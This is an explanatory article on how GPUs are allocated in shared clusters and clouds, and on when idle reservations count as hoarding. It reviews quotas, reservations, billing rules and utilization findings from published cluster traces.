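# Quota hoarding and idle reservations in shared GPU clusters and cloud accounts

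## How GPUs are shared out, and when idle ones count as hoarded

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that carries out many calculations in parallel. Companies and universities use GPUs to train artificial intelligence models and then to run the finished models, which is called inference or serving. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. Other chips, such as Google's tensor processing units, do the same work, and the word "accelerator" covers them all. Accelerators are expensive and few teams need the same number every day, so most organizations either rent them from a cloud provider or pool them in a cluster, a large group of networked machines with common rules about who may use what.

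Shared clusters often have a long queue and idle GPUs at the same time. On the cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), the median request for several GPUs waited two days, while the GPUs' average compute utilization was 29%. Not all of this idle capacity is hoarded. Some idle GPUs are of no use to anyone in the queue, some are a sensible reserve against failures, and some are held by teams only because they doubt they would get them back if they gave them up. Most of the terms for telling these cases apart come from the way a cluster allocates its machines.

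### Jobs, priorities and quotas

A user of a shared cluster normally submits a job instead of choosing a machine. A job is a program together with a request for the number of GPUs, the number of ordinary processors (CPUs) and the amount of memory it needs. A program called the scheduler decides which job runs where and when, and jobs that it cannot place wait in a queue. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that Google built to do this. Borg divides each job into tasks. For each task, it finds the machines that could run it, scores them and picks one.

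Every Borg job also has a priority, a number for its importance relative to other jobs. If the chosen machine has too little room for an important task, Borg preempts less important tasks there, which means it stops them, lowest priority first, until the new one fits, and puts them back in the queue. A spot job is a cheap, low-priority job that runs on spare capacity and can be preempted. Google does not allow production tasks to preempt one another, because one eviction could set off a cascade of others.

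A quota is the most capacity a team may request at one time, and it determines whether a job may compete for machines at all. In Borg, a quota is a list of resource quantities at a given priority for a given period, typically some months, and Borg rejects any job that exceeds it on submission. Because a quota only limits requests, a team with a quota of 100 GPUs may hold none of them today, and a team well within its quota may still have to wait. For production jobs, its most important work, Google limits quota to the resources that exist, so a job within quota will usually run. At the lowest priority, every user has unlimited quota but no assurance that anything will run.

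In Kant, a scheduler from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, a job must pass a quota check and then a check for free GPUs, and it waits if it fails either (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, *Kant*, 2025). A training job that spreads over 64 GPUs usually cannot start with 40, so the scheduler starts all of it or none of it. If such a job is at the head of a strict queue, free GPUs accumulate unused while the jobs behind it wait. Kant can let smaller jobs go ahead and preempt them once the large job has waited too long.

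Kant's operators also choose between isolated quotas, where unused quota stays with its owner, and shared quotas, where other teams may borrow it. Google Cloud's tutorial *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE* gives a small example of borrowing. Two teams each have a quota of 10 CPUs and may borrow up to 5 more. When team B stops submitting jobs, team A's use rises to 15. When team B resumes, team A's use drops back to 9, within its own quota. GPUs can be shared in the same way, but the tutorial's jobs last only ten seconds, so the borrowed processors are free again almost immediately. A training run can last for weeks, and the owner of the quota must then either wait or rely on the scheduler to preempt the borrower. Kant has a form of preemption for this situation.

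Without borrowing, problems arise mostly because administrators set quotas for weeks or months, while demand changes by the hour. In the university cluster that *DeepShare* (2026) profiles, groups used up their quotas in daytime bursts, then left their allocations idle until the next burst.

A reservation is a stronger claim than a quota because it sets capacity aside for one holder, whether or not the holder uses it. In Borg, a team can use a reservation, called an "alloc", to keep resources on a machine for a future task or between stopping one task and starting the next. An unused reservation keeps other people's jobs off the reserved capacity, which unused quota may not do.

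### The cloud counterparts, and who pays

Cloud providers use the same arrangements but charge customers. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, every new account has a default quota in each region, and a request that would exceed it fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. AWS counts these quotas in virtual CPUs, even for GPU machines. The default for the GPU families is zero in the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, so a new customer there has to request an increase before renting any GPU machine. The quota costs nothing, and it does not guarantee that AWS will have a machine available.

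The simplest thing to rent is an on-demand instance, a virtual machine with no long-term commitment. The customer pays for every second it runs, whether it is busy or idle. This gives the customer a reason to stop an idle instance, but if they do, another customer may take the capacity.

A capacity reservation removes that risk, but AWS charges the on-demand rate for reserved machines whether they run or not. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer who reserves 20 instances, runs 15, and pays for 15 active instances and 5 unused ones. Google Cloud's *About reservations* describes the same rule, with the charge continuing until the reservation ends. Both providers count a reservation against the customer's quota even while it is empty. Google Cloud is stricter about shared reservations. A project that reserves 10 units, shares them with other projects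 and uses 2 itself has used up quota for 12.

With a long-term commitment, the customer promises to pay for a certain amount of computing in return for a lower price. AWS sells one kind, called Reserved Instances, which it recommends for work that will run for at least a year. It charges for every hour, whether or not a matching instance runs. Customers use commitments mainly to lower the price and capacity reservations to secure availability, and many combine the two. In Google Cloud's example, a customer has a commitment for 3 virtual CPUs, a reservation for 10, and 5 in use. The customer pays the discounted price for 3 and the full price for the other 7, including 5 that are idle.

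One team can leave reserved GPUs idle while another pays for them. When several AWS accounts share a reservation, each pays for what it uses, and by default the owner pays for the rest. Since 2024, the owner has been able to assign the bill for the unused part to another account that agrees to take it (AWS, *Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, 2024). On Google Cloud, a project pays for shared capacity while using it, and the owner pays for the rest.

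Internal prices within a company can work in much the same way. Google charges its teams more for high-priority quota than for low-priority quota. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at the Chinese internet group Alibaba that bills 81 departments for what each job requests. High-priority jobs there cost more than spot jobs and, unlike them, are safe from preemption. If an organization hands out GPUs free of charge, the holder of an idle one pays nothing, and only the people in the queue are worse off. An allocation rule is strategy-proof if no user can gain by misstating what they need. A free quota is not strategy-proof, because a team that exaggerates its needs gets more protection at no charge.

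### Five steps from owned to usefully busy

An organization can lose GPU capacity at several points between buying a GPU and getting a useful result from it. The table counts GPUs at five stages: those the organization owns, those that some team's quota covers, those the scheduler has assigned to a job, those that are busy, and those that are busy with useful work. The figures are averages over one day for an invented cluster of 1,000 GPUs.

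| Step | GPUs remaining | What dropped out since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 1,000 | |
| Covered by quota | 970 | 30 under repair or not yet given to any team |
| Assigned to a job | 930 | 25 scattered in ones and twos that no waiting job can use; 15 within the quota of a team with nothing to run |
| Busy | 420 | 200 on standby for traffic peaks and failures; 150 in open notebooks; 90 with jobs that are still loading data or failed to start; 70 in forgotten sessions |
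| Usefully busy | 90 | 60 running work that nobody wants; the other 360 using a quarter of their processing units on average |

The allocation ratio is the share of all GPUs that the scheduler has assigned to some job, here 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. A manager who sees only this figure will conclude that the cluster is full and that it is time to buy more. Utilization is how busy the assigned GPUs are, and its value depends on which counter one reads. A GPU contains many small processing units, known on Nvidia's chips as streaming multiprocessors. A coarse counter registers the GPU as busy when any program at all is computing on it, and gives 420 out of 930, or 45%. A finer counter measures the share of processing units that are active. If the busy GPUs use a quarter of theirs, the finer counter gives the equivalent of 105 fully active GPUs, or 11% of those assigned. Taking out the work that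 nobody wants leaves 90, which is 9% of what the organization owns. The losses multiply:

0.97 × 0.96 × 0.45 × 0.21 ≈ 0.09

All of these percentages are correct, and they describe the same cluster at the same moment. Li and colleagues report a similar gap in Alibaba's cluster, where the average allocation ratio was 93% but the median use of the processing units in online inference, the largest class of work, was 6%. The final figure of 90 is an amount of work expressed in whole GPUs. It does not mean that the organization could give the other 910 to somebody else, because a program that uses a quarter of a GPU's processing units may leave no memory for a second program.

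*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's measure of accelerator use, "ML Productivity Goodput", which multiplies a similar chain of fractions. The first is the share of the fleet's total chip-time in which a job has every chip it needs at the same time. The second is the share of that time in which the job makes progress. Progress counts only once the job has saved it in a checkpoint, a stored copy from which it can restart, so work lost to a crash or a preemption is excluded. The third compares the program's ideal running time with its actual one. This measure identifies slow software more precisely than the five steps do, but it has no separate place for quotas, and an efficient program scores well even if nobody needs its output, a kind of waste that no hardware counter can detect.

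Most disputes about hoarding concern the gap between assigned GPUs and busy ones. Some assigned GPUs never get a chance to compute. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that 52.70% of Alibaba's public records were for jobs that received enough GPUs but never became ready, meaning that they never finished fetching their software, starting up and preparing to run. This is a share of records, not of GPU time, so it doesn't show that half the cluster was idle.

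Other GPUs go idle in the middle of a job. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of idleness that a simple monitor would lump together. In "deep idle", no program is loaded on the GPU. In "execution-idle", a program is loaded, but for at least five seconds the GPU's computing and memory activity stays below 5% and its communication below one gigabyte per second. The distinction matters for electricity use as well as for blame. One GPU in the study drew about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive, against about 35 watts with no program loaded.

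Whether a GPU counts as idle also depends on the time window. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) counts a machine as idle only after 30 minutes below 5% utilization. If a researcher runs a two-minute calculation every 20 minutes, the GPU is idle most of the day under the five-second rule of Lei and colleagues, but never idle under the 30-minute rule. A short window suits energy accounting, but a longer one is safer for deciding whether to take a GPU away from someone.

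### Idle, stranded, spare or hoarded

An idle reservation is reserved or assigned capacity that does no work. Monitoring data can support the claim that capacity is idle, but that claim implies nothing about the holder's motive.

Stranded capacity consists of free GPUs that no waiting job can use. Verma and colleagues use the word for resources that are unusable because another resource on the same machine has run out, as when a machine has free GPUs but no free CPUs. GPUs can also be stranded because they are scattered across the cluster. A two-GPU job on an eight-GPU machine leaves six GPUs that cannot serve a request for eight, and a large training job may need all of its GPUs behind the same network switch. Stranded GPUs are not hoarded, because nobody holds them. How many there are also depends on which jobs are waiting. If every job in the queue needs eight GPUs on one machine, the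 six left over are stranded, but a job that needs only four could use four of them.

Headroom is spare capacity kept for traffic peaks, failures or growth. Both users and operators keep it. According to Wongpanich and colleagues, Google deliberately leaves some machines underused so that important jobs can start more easily. Headroom kept for one user can become stranded capacity for others. An early version of Borg's scheduler spread tasks thinly over all the machines, which left room on each machine for a sudden load but broke up the free space that large tasks needed.

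Over-provisioning means requesting or renting more capacity than the work needs. It may come from caution, a bad estimate or copying last month's settings.

Hoarding means keeping capacity idle because giving it up is risky or because holding it brings an advantage, when doing so harms others more than it protects the holder. A utilization chart shows neither the holder's reason nor whether the harm outweighs the protection, but two tests can reveal both.

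The return test is whether the holder would release the capacity if they could have it back at once and on the same terms. Those terms include the price, the number and type of GPUs, and whatever the holder had loaded on them. The result is most informative when compared with whether the holder would release the GPUs today with no promise of return. A holder who would release them without the promise is merely careless. One who would release them only with the promise is keeping them for fear of losing them, and better rules could free the GPUs. One who would refuse even with the promise either needs the GPUs in place or gains something from holding them, such as a larger share of next year's budget.

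Alibaba runs something close to this test in production. Its users can mark a high-priority task as "Standby" for a chosen period. The cluster then puts the task to sleep, lends its GPUs to spot jobs and evicts those jobs when the owner wants to resume, which takes 13 seconds on average. Li and colleagues found that owners do release capacity this way, mostly around midnight. But Alibaba also pays them a rebate, so the evidence does not separate the effect of getting GPUs back quickly from that of the money.

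The cost test asks whether the protection justifies the cost to others. In rough form, suppose a team keeps *n* GPUs idle for *t* hours. Let *p* be the probability that it needs them in that time, *L* the loss it would suffer if it had to go through the ordinary queue, and *v* the value of one GPU-hour to the people waiting. The holding fails the test when

*v* × *n* × *t* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a team holds eight GPUs idle for twelve hours, and each of those 96 GPU-hours is worth $3 to someone in the queue. Holding them costs others $288. If the team has a 1% chance of needing the GPUs and would lose $5,000 without them, the protection is worth $50, so holding them is not justified. It would be justified if the team stood to lose $100,000, because the protection would then be worth $1,000.

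Nobody in a real cluster knows these numbers precisely, but the inequality shows what to look for. When the queue is empty, or no waiting job could use the GPUs, *v* is close to zero and holding them does others no harm, though it may still waste the owner's money. A cloud customer who pays the full rate for an idle reservation presumably values the protection at least that much. But if the price is fixed and machines are scarce, the customer who went without might have valued them more, so the payment doesn't prove that the reservation is worth the harm to others.

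### Applying the tests to hard cases

The owner of a forgotten virtual machine neither fears losing it nor gains from holding it, and would give it up without being promised anything. The machine is therefore an idle reservation and not hoarded, though the person in the queue loses just as much. A guarantee of quick return wouldn't free it, because its owner doesn't know it exists, but an expiry date would. Google Cloud lets customers set a date on which a reservation is automatically deleted.

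Some users run pointless work on their GPUs to escape rules that take idle ones away. Every counter shows activity, but the motive is the same as in ordinary hoarding, because these users would stop if they could be sure of getting the GPU back. Running the work also uses more electricity than leaving the GPU idle. The definition of hoarding should therefore cover this practice, with "idle" taken to mean doing no useful work. It remains unclear which work counts as pointless. An administrator who reads only the counters cannot tell sham work from a real experiment with a one-in-fifty chance of success.

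A low utilization figure makes a GPU look more available than it is when a model fills the GPU's memory but hardly uses its processors. According to Li and colleagues, generative models that answer users' requests at Alibaba take up 94% of GPU memory and only 5% of the processing units. The model must stay in memory to answer requests, so the service cannot release the GPU between them without having to reload the model. The unused processing units resemble stranded capacity more than hoarded capacity, because a second large model would not fit in the remaining memory. A small model might fit, but the means of sharing one GPU do not yet isolate programs well enough for services that must respond quickly. By these tests, the single GPU is not hoarded, but a team that runs ten copies of the model where four would meet its peak load still has to justify the other six.

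A failover copy of a service, which stands ready to take over when the main copy breaks down, usually passes the cost test because the loss without it would be large, even though it is unlikely to be needed. Its owner may well refuse, with good reason, to release it even if promised the GPUs back on demand. A service that can tolerate a minute's interruption could lend its GPUs to spot jobs under a scheme like Alibaba's, but one that must recover within a second could not. The promise may also fail when a whole site goes down, because every service there needs replacement GPUs at the same time. One failover copy counts as headroom, but whether a second or third does depends on how likely several copies are to fail together.

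A notebook left open overnight is harder to classify. A notebook is an interactive programming session in which the user runs code piece by piece and the results stay in memory. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most platforms tie a GPU to the session from start to finish, although the user spends much of that time reading and editing. In the paper's records from the software company Adobe, reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time. The paper also reports that many users leave notebooks running to avoid the hassle of shutting them down. That sounds like neglect. Keeping a session open because the morning queue is long is different, but it looks the same on a usage chart.

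Even that user's answer to the return test depends on the platform. If releasing the GPU wipes out the session, getting a GPU back in the morning is not a return on the same terms. NotebookOS, the system that Carver and colleagues built, keeps the session alive and attaches a GPU only while code is running, so users don't have to hold a GPU to preserve their session. Avoiding an hour of reloading seems a poor reason to block a GPU for twelve hours. But on the university cluster in *DeepShare*, people submitted far fewer jobs at night, and an idle GPU harms nobody if nobody is waiting for it. Settling this case with the tests therefore requires knowing why the user left the session open, what closing it would have destroyed, and whether there was a queue.

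Whether GPUs kept for a deadline next week count as hoarded depends almost entirely on the return test. The team doesn't need them today and would release them if it were certain to get them back on Monday. Some cloud customers can buy that certainty. AWS lets them book capacity for a future date, with billing from that date and a minimum duration, and where such a booking is available, there is little reason to hold the machines now. Many internal clusters don't offer advance booking. If a team needs 64 GPUs for a two-day run, or 3,072 GPU-hours, and keeps them for the seven days beforehand, it withholds 10,752 GPU-hours from others, more than three times what the run itself uses.

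If the normal wait for a large job is two days, and sometimes a week, a team that releases its idle GPUs could miss its deadline. Whether the holding is excessive depends on what the deadline is worth and who else is waiting. The tests do not settle that for an outsider, nor do they settle it for the team, because the length of the queue depends partly on how many other teams are also holding idle GPUs.

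## What cluster traces show about requested and used GPUs

Judging whether somebody is hoarding GPUs requires knowing how many sit idle, for how long, and who is waiting for them. Most of the public evidence comes from cluster traces, which are records that operators collect automatically while a cluster runs and sometimes release for research. Traces from companies, universities and a national computing center show that many jobs use far less GPU capacity than their users requested, but few of the traces show why.

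### What a trace records and leaves out

A trace usually combines two logs. The scheduler's log records, for each job, the account that submitted it, the number of GPUs requested, the start and end times, and how the job ended. The monitoring log holds readings from each GPU, taken at intervals from a tenth of a second to a minute. Researchers join the two by working out which GPUs each job held at each moment, but this step can fail. A monitoring program ran on Princeton University's cluster for several months, but according to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* the researchers could match jobs to GPUs precisely only for the last ten days, so they analyzed only those.

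Measured utilization also depends on the counter. The most common one, which Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool displays, is coarse. On Nvidia's A100, a program that keeps just one of the 108 processing units busy can show up as 100% utilization. Nvidia's newer monitoring software, DCGM, offers both a coarse and a finer counter, so readers need to know which one a DCGM study used.

Traces contain little information about what a job was for. Alibaba's scheduler handles jobs as sealed software packages, so Weng, Xiao and colleagues, in *MLaaS in the Wild*, could not tell from the scheduler's records whether a job was training a model or running one. They examined some jobs by hand for clues. Traces often omit quotas too. To test a scheduler on Venus, a public trace from 2020, *DeepShare* had to sort the users into 12 artificial groups and invent a quota for each.

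Traces also omit jobs that users wanted to run but never submitted. On the Princeton cluster, users requested a single GPU for 95% of jobs, and the researchers suspect that long waits for multiple GPUs discourage people from requesting them. If so, the recorded queue understates demand for GPUs.

### Three earlier traces

Microsoft released one of the first large traces of this kind. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs that ran over 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, the company's internal service for training models. Philly had thousands of GPUs, shared by 14 groups. Most of the GPUs were assigned to jobs, but those GPUs were busy only 52.3% of the time on average. Real use was probably lower, because only a coarse counter of GPU activity was available, and Jeon and colleagues treat their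 figure as an upper bound.

Weng and colleagues studied an Alibaba cluster of 6,742 GPUs during July and August 2020. More than 1,300 people used it, and they could request a fraction of a GPU. The median request was half a GPU, while median use was 0.042 of one, about a twelfth as much. Users also over-requested CPUs and memory, which suggests that GPU scarcity was not the only reason. The median request was 6 virtual CPUs and 29 gigabytes of memory, while median use was 1.4 virtual CPUs and 3.5 gigabytes. Several tasks could take turns on one GPU, so the scheduler limited the wasted hardware by packing tasks onto about half as many GPUs as users had requested.

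Alibaba probably held some of that cluster's idle capacity in reserve itself. On machines with the best GPUs, only 49% of the GPUs were allocated to tasks, compared with more than 70% on machines with cheaper ones. Yet one in ten tasks on the high-end V100 GPUs waited at least 3.8 hours, while one in ten on the oldest GPUs waited at least six minutes. Alibaba kept the best machines for a small number of demanding tasks, and according to the researchers, this policy shortened the average wait for everybody.

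CloudBrain-I is a research cluster of about 1,100 GPUs at Peng Cheng Laboratory in China. Yang, Ye and colleagues recorded its jobs for 328 days in 2020 and 2021 for *Tear Up the Bubble Boom*. The average job used 21.24% of its GPUs, and more than half of the jobs used no more than 20% of either the GPUs or their memory. Here too the share of assigned GPUs seemed high. Most of the users were students and junior researchers still testing their programs, whereas Philly mainly trained models for products.

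### Two high figures that measure something else

Reported GPU utilization is much higher on Perlmutter, a supercomputer with 6,144 GPUs at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, but the figure is an average of each job's peak. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) took the highest reading from each of 118,276 jobs from July 2024 and averaged them to get 71.77%. A job that computes at full power for ten seconds and then waits an hour for data can count as 100%.

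Sencan and colleagues also scored how much each job's utilization fluctuated and found most jobs steady. They scaled each part of the score to the most erratic job, so a low score means only that a job fluctuated less than the extremes. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the peaks are representative.

In the Perlmutter sample, 14.11% of jobs never used their GPUs, but these jobs took up only 3.06% of the machine time. The average wait in the queue was 0.04 hours, or less than three minutes, and an idle GPU harms few people when the queue is that short. The sample covers only jobs in the center's regular service class, so it may not represent the whole machine.

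The Kant scheduler paper reports an even higher figure, but it measures how many GPUs were assigned, not how hard they worked. Zeng and colleagues observed an allocation ratio of about 93% on a hundred-GPU inference cluster. Demand was just below capacity and no jobs were waiting, so leaving the other 7% unassigned delayed no one. Some assigned GPUs never start useful work, as Zhang and Liao found in Alibaba's 2026 trace.

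Zeng and colleagues also report quota use, which is unusual. On the clusters they studied, each tenant (a team or customer with its own share) has a separate quota for each GPU model. The proportion of quota used varies between tenants, but they give no overall average. Separate quotas add another way for capacity to go unused, because a tenant with spare quota for one model can't use it for another. However, quota can also go unused when no GPUs are idle. If the quotas add up to more GPUs than the cluster contains, the cluster may be completely busy while every tenant has quota left.

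The Kant paper also indicates how much capacity can go unused when free GPUs are scattered across machines. On a training cluster of 8,000 GPUs, packing jobs more tightly reduced the share of partly occupied machines from 8.5% to below 1%, and the typical allocation ratio rose by about 4.6%. That increase amounts to hundreds of GPUs, but it is small compared with the gap between assigned and busy GPUs in the other traces.

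### Long queues beside idle processors

The Princeton study, published in October 2026, has the clearest case of long waits despite low GPU use. Over ten days in autumn 2024, 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs to the cluster's 319 A100 GPUs. The researchers read the finer counter every tenth of a second. Average utilization across the cluster was 29%, but half of the jobs averaged less than 5%. The median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several GPUs. The two-day figure is based on 343 jobs, only seven of which needed more than one machine.

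If people wait two hours for a single GPU, most GPUs are presumably allocated nearly all the time, so it does not follow that 71% of them were free. The scheduler gives each GPU to one job at a time, and no other job can use the capacity left idle. Most of the unused capacity was therefore inside running jobs, and a shorter queue or a larger quota would not have released it.

Princeton's users also had to state in advance how long each job would run, and only about a fifth came within a factor of two. Around a third of the jobs hit their time limit. For many others, users requested far more time than the job needed. The scheduler then has to find a longer gap for the job and plan the rest of the queue around the wrong end time. The extra time doesn't leave a GPU idle, because the GPU becomes free when the job ends.

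The most recent trace comes from a university cluster of 756 GPUs, where Lei and colleagues took readings every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the time, had a program loaded but inactive for 15%, and showed some activity for the remaining 61%. A GPU counted as active when at least one compute or memory counter read above 5%, so the 61% doesn't measure how hard the GPUs worked.

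### Quotas for a month, demand by the hour

DeepShare, from September 2026, examines the quota itself as a different cause. It profiles a university cluster of 219 GPUs. The cluster's managers had divided the GPUs among 12 groups, with quotas fixed for a month. Average compute utilization over one week was 19.8%.

People can wait while GPUs sit idle under such quotas. In an invented example, two groups, A and B, have 18 GPUs each, about the average for a group in that cluster, and neither may borrow from the other.

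| Time | GPUs A wants | GPUs B wants | GPUs that users wait for | GPUs idle | Wait if A and B pooled their GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 30 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 12 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 03:00 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

At ten in the morning, group A submits a batch of experiments. Its first jobs take all 18 GPUs, and the jobs that need the other 12 wait. Group B is using only 4 of its GPUs, so 14 stand idle a few racks away. In the afternoon the groups change places. For each moment, adding up over the groups,

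GPUs that users wait for = sum of max(0, wanted − quota)

GPUs idle = sum of max(0, quota − wanted)

One group's surplus never offsets another's shortfall, so the total surplus and total shortfall can both be large at once. If the groups pooled their GPUs, jobs would wait only when combined demand exceeded 36 GPUs.

Better monthly planning would not solve this. If the administrators raised A's quota to 30 and cut B's to 6, the morning queue would disappear, but in the afternoon B would wait for 20 GPUs while A left 18 idle. To cover both groups' peaks with fixed quotas, the university would need 56 GPUs, although the two groups never want more than 38 at the same time. The quota rule alone causes the waste in this example, since nobody exaggerates a request or refuses to give up GPUs.

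Users of the real cluster also submitted jobs in daytime bursts, mostly between 10:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00. The scheduler made delays worse by starting jobs in the order they arrived, so a quick test could get stuck behind a long training run. Short jobs, which had a median running time of less than 30 minutes, waited a median of 47 minutes. They made up 62% of submissions but used only 11% of the GPU time.

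It is unclear how much of the missing 80% of utilization was due to quotas. Part of it came from quiet nights, as in the last row of the table, when borrowing would not have helped because nobody was waiting. Another part came from jobs that held a whole GPU and used little of it. The researchers' simulation adds to the uncertainty. When they replayed the cluster's jobs in order of arrival under strictly fixed quotas, the average wait was 98,000 seconds (27 hours), compared with 4,466 seconds (about 74 minutes) on the actual cluster. Either the managers enforced the quotas less strictly than the description suggests, or the simulation exaggerates the harm from strict quotas.

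DeepShare's proposed scheduler lets groups borrow idle GPUs while protecting what each group has a right to. Users label their jobs as guaranteed or best-effort. Guaranteed jobs count against the quota. Best-effort jobs run on spare capacity, up to twice the group's quota by default, and the scheduler may preempt them. It decides whose guaranteed jobs come next by calculating, for each group,

guaranteed GPUs it now has ÷ the smaller of its quota and its guaranteed demand

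A group with a quota of 18 GPUs scores 0.5 if it wants 10 and has 5. It scores 1 if it wants 40 and has 18, so asking for more than its quota gains it no priority. The scheduler serves the lowest score first and, among groups with similar scores, favors jobs predicted to finish soon. It also places two jobs on one GPU if neither is predicted to slow down too much. In a test with 50 jobs on 16 GPUs, borrowing alone reduced the average wait from 705 to 444 seconds. With GPU sharing, the average wait was 691 seconds under fixed quotas and 233 seconds with borrowing. The test was small, and its jobs came from researchers who had no reason to mislabel them.

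Microsoft's older cluster, Philly, lent unused GPUs to any group that had more work, and it could preempt the borrowers when the cluster was nearly full. Its traces suggest why jobs still wait when groups can borrow. For jobs that needed two or more GPUs, Jeon and colleagues separated the delays that arose because the group had used up its quota from those that arose because the free GPUs were too scattered. Scattered GPUs caused about 80% of the waiting time, so most of the waiting was due to stranded capacity that no group was holding. Even when a third of all GPUs were free, fewer than 4.5% of the machines were completely empty.

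### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The figures in the table's last column measure different things. ZTE's figure is nearly five times that of the university in DeepShare, but this does not show that ZTE's scheduler keeps its GPUs nearly five times as busy.

| Source | Cluster and period | Reading | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Microsoft, thousands of GPUs, 75 days in 2017 | Coarse utilization, every minute | GPUs in use | 52.3% busy |
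| Weng and colleagues | Alibaba, 6,742 GPUs, two months in 2020 | Use of processing units, every 15 seconds | Median task | 0.042 GPUs used, 0.5 requested |
| Yang and colleagues | Peng Cheng Laboratory, about 1,100 GPUs, 328 days in 2020–21 | GPU utilization, every 15 seconds | Average over jobs | 21.24% |
| Sencan and colleagues | Perlmutter, 6,144 GPUs, July 2024 | GPU utilization, every 10 seconds | Average of each job's peak | 71.77% |
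| *Plenty of Room in the Middle* | Princeton, 319 GPUs, 10 days in 2024 | Share of processing units active, every 0.1 seconds | Whole cluster | 29% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Inference cluster on the Kant scheduler, hundred-GPU scale | Assignment to a job | Whole cluster | About 93% assigned |
| *DeepShare* | University, 219 GPUs, one week | Compute utilization from DCGM | Whole cluster | 19.8% |
| Lei and colleagues | University, 756 GPUs, 31 days in 2026 | Any activity above a threshold, every second | Time within jobs of two hours or more | 61% active |

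Reported utilization depends on whether researchers average over jobs or over GPU time, as well as on which counter they use. If a cluster runs nine one-hour tests that each use 5% of a GPU and one 91-hour training run that uses 80%, the average is 12.5% over jobs but 73% over GPU time. If every test also briefly hits 100%, the average of the jobs' peaks is close to 100%. CloudBrain-I's 21.24% is an average over jobs. Small jobs weigh heavily in it, because 60% of the jobs used only one GPU but together took up only about 20% of the GPU time.

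Studies also select different jobs. Lei and colleagues leave out jobs shorter than two hours to exclude debugging, which was much of what CloudBrain-I's users did. Only some studies count GPUs that aren't assigned to any job. Surveys of companies' cloud use define their percentages in still other ways. Comparisons are safer within one study, as when Jeon and colleagues compare jobs of different sizes using the same counter on the same cluster.

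### Innocent reasons for an idle GPU

Many jobs leave a GPU idle because something else in the machine is too slow. For example, CPUs have to fetch and prepare a batch of images before a GPU can train on it. Weng and colleagues attribute the low GPU use in their trace mainly to competition for CPUs and similar resources, rather than to a lack of work for the GPUs. Lei and colleagues examined what happened just before a GPU with a loaded program went idle, and found a data transfer between the GPU and the rest of the machine in 48% of cases and traffic to storage over the network in 17%.

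GPUs that train a model together also wait for one another, because they have to exchange results after every step. Jeon and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on two GPUs and measured 57.7% utilization with both in one server. Utilization fell to 49.6% with the GPUs in two servers, and to about 37% with other jobs competing for the same connections. On Princeton's cluster, one job with 16 GPUs was completely idle for one second in every seven, apparently while its GPUs synchronized. The users of such jobs need all their GPUs and could not release any during the pauses.

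Debugging produces longer gaps because a person has to read an error message and change the code. On CloudBrain-I, GPUs in debugging sessions were idle 77.7% of the time, but this idle time was only 3.3% of the GPU time of all jobs. Ordinary jobs were idle for a much smaller share of their time, but they used so much more GPU time in total that their idle time made up another 12%. Yang and colleagues think that start-up and data processing before and after the main computation may explain most of the gaps in ordinary jobs.

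Mistakes account for some of the rest. In about 24% of CloudBrain-I's GPU jobs, at least one GPU was never used, possibly because the user had misconfigured the training software. At Princeton, 1,043 jobs ended in less than a minute without using their GPUs, and all but two reported success. Their users had probably requested a GPU by accident for a program that didn't need one.

Failed jobs waste GPUs that look busy. On Philly, 30.7% of jobs failed or were stopped by their users, and these jobs took up about 55% of the GPU time. Not all of that was wasted, since a researcher may stop a run once it has answered the question. But unreadable input files alone caused about a quarter of the GPU time lost in failed runs. Failed jobs averaged 60% utilization, compared with 52% for successful ones, so a manager who rewarded high utilization would have favored failed jobs.

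### What a trace can prove about intent

Traces from companies and universities over nearly a decade clearly show that many users hold more GPU capacity than their programs use. The gap appears with both coarse and fine counters. Errors in the coarse counter can't explain it, because they make GPUs look busier than they are.

The traces also put an upper limit on the simplest form of hoarding, which is taking a GPU and never using it. Unused GPUs accounted for 3.06% of machine time in the Perlmutter sample, 2.82% of reserved GPU time at Princeton and 4.18% of GPU time on CloudBrain-I. Some of this was accidental. At Princeton, most of it came from about 44 jobs that each ran for more than eight hours. Any larger-scale hoarding would have to occur in jobs that do some work, or through reservations and quotas that never appear in a job log.

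It is much harder to establish why users hold idle GPUs. On CloudBrain-I, about 40% of debugging sessions ran close to or beyond the eight-hour limit. In one, the user worked for about three hours, and the session then ran until the scheduler ended it. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to users forgetting to stop their sessions. That is plausible, but, as with notebooks left open overnight, the record would look the same if the user feared having to queue again or had left for a meeting and meant to come back. Traces don't record the holder's answer to the return test.

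The same problem affects the 24% of GPU time that Lei and colleagues found with no program loaded. They point out that some jobs begin by downloading a large model, which can leave the GPU empty for a while. If anyone on that cluster was holding GPUs just in case, much of that time would also fall within the 24%, and the counters cannot distinguish it from time spent downloading.

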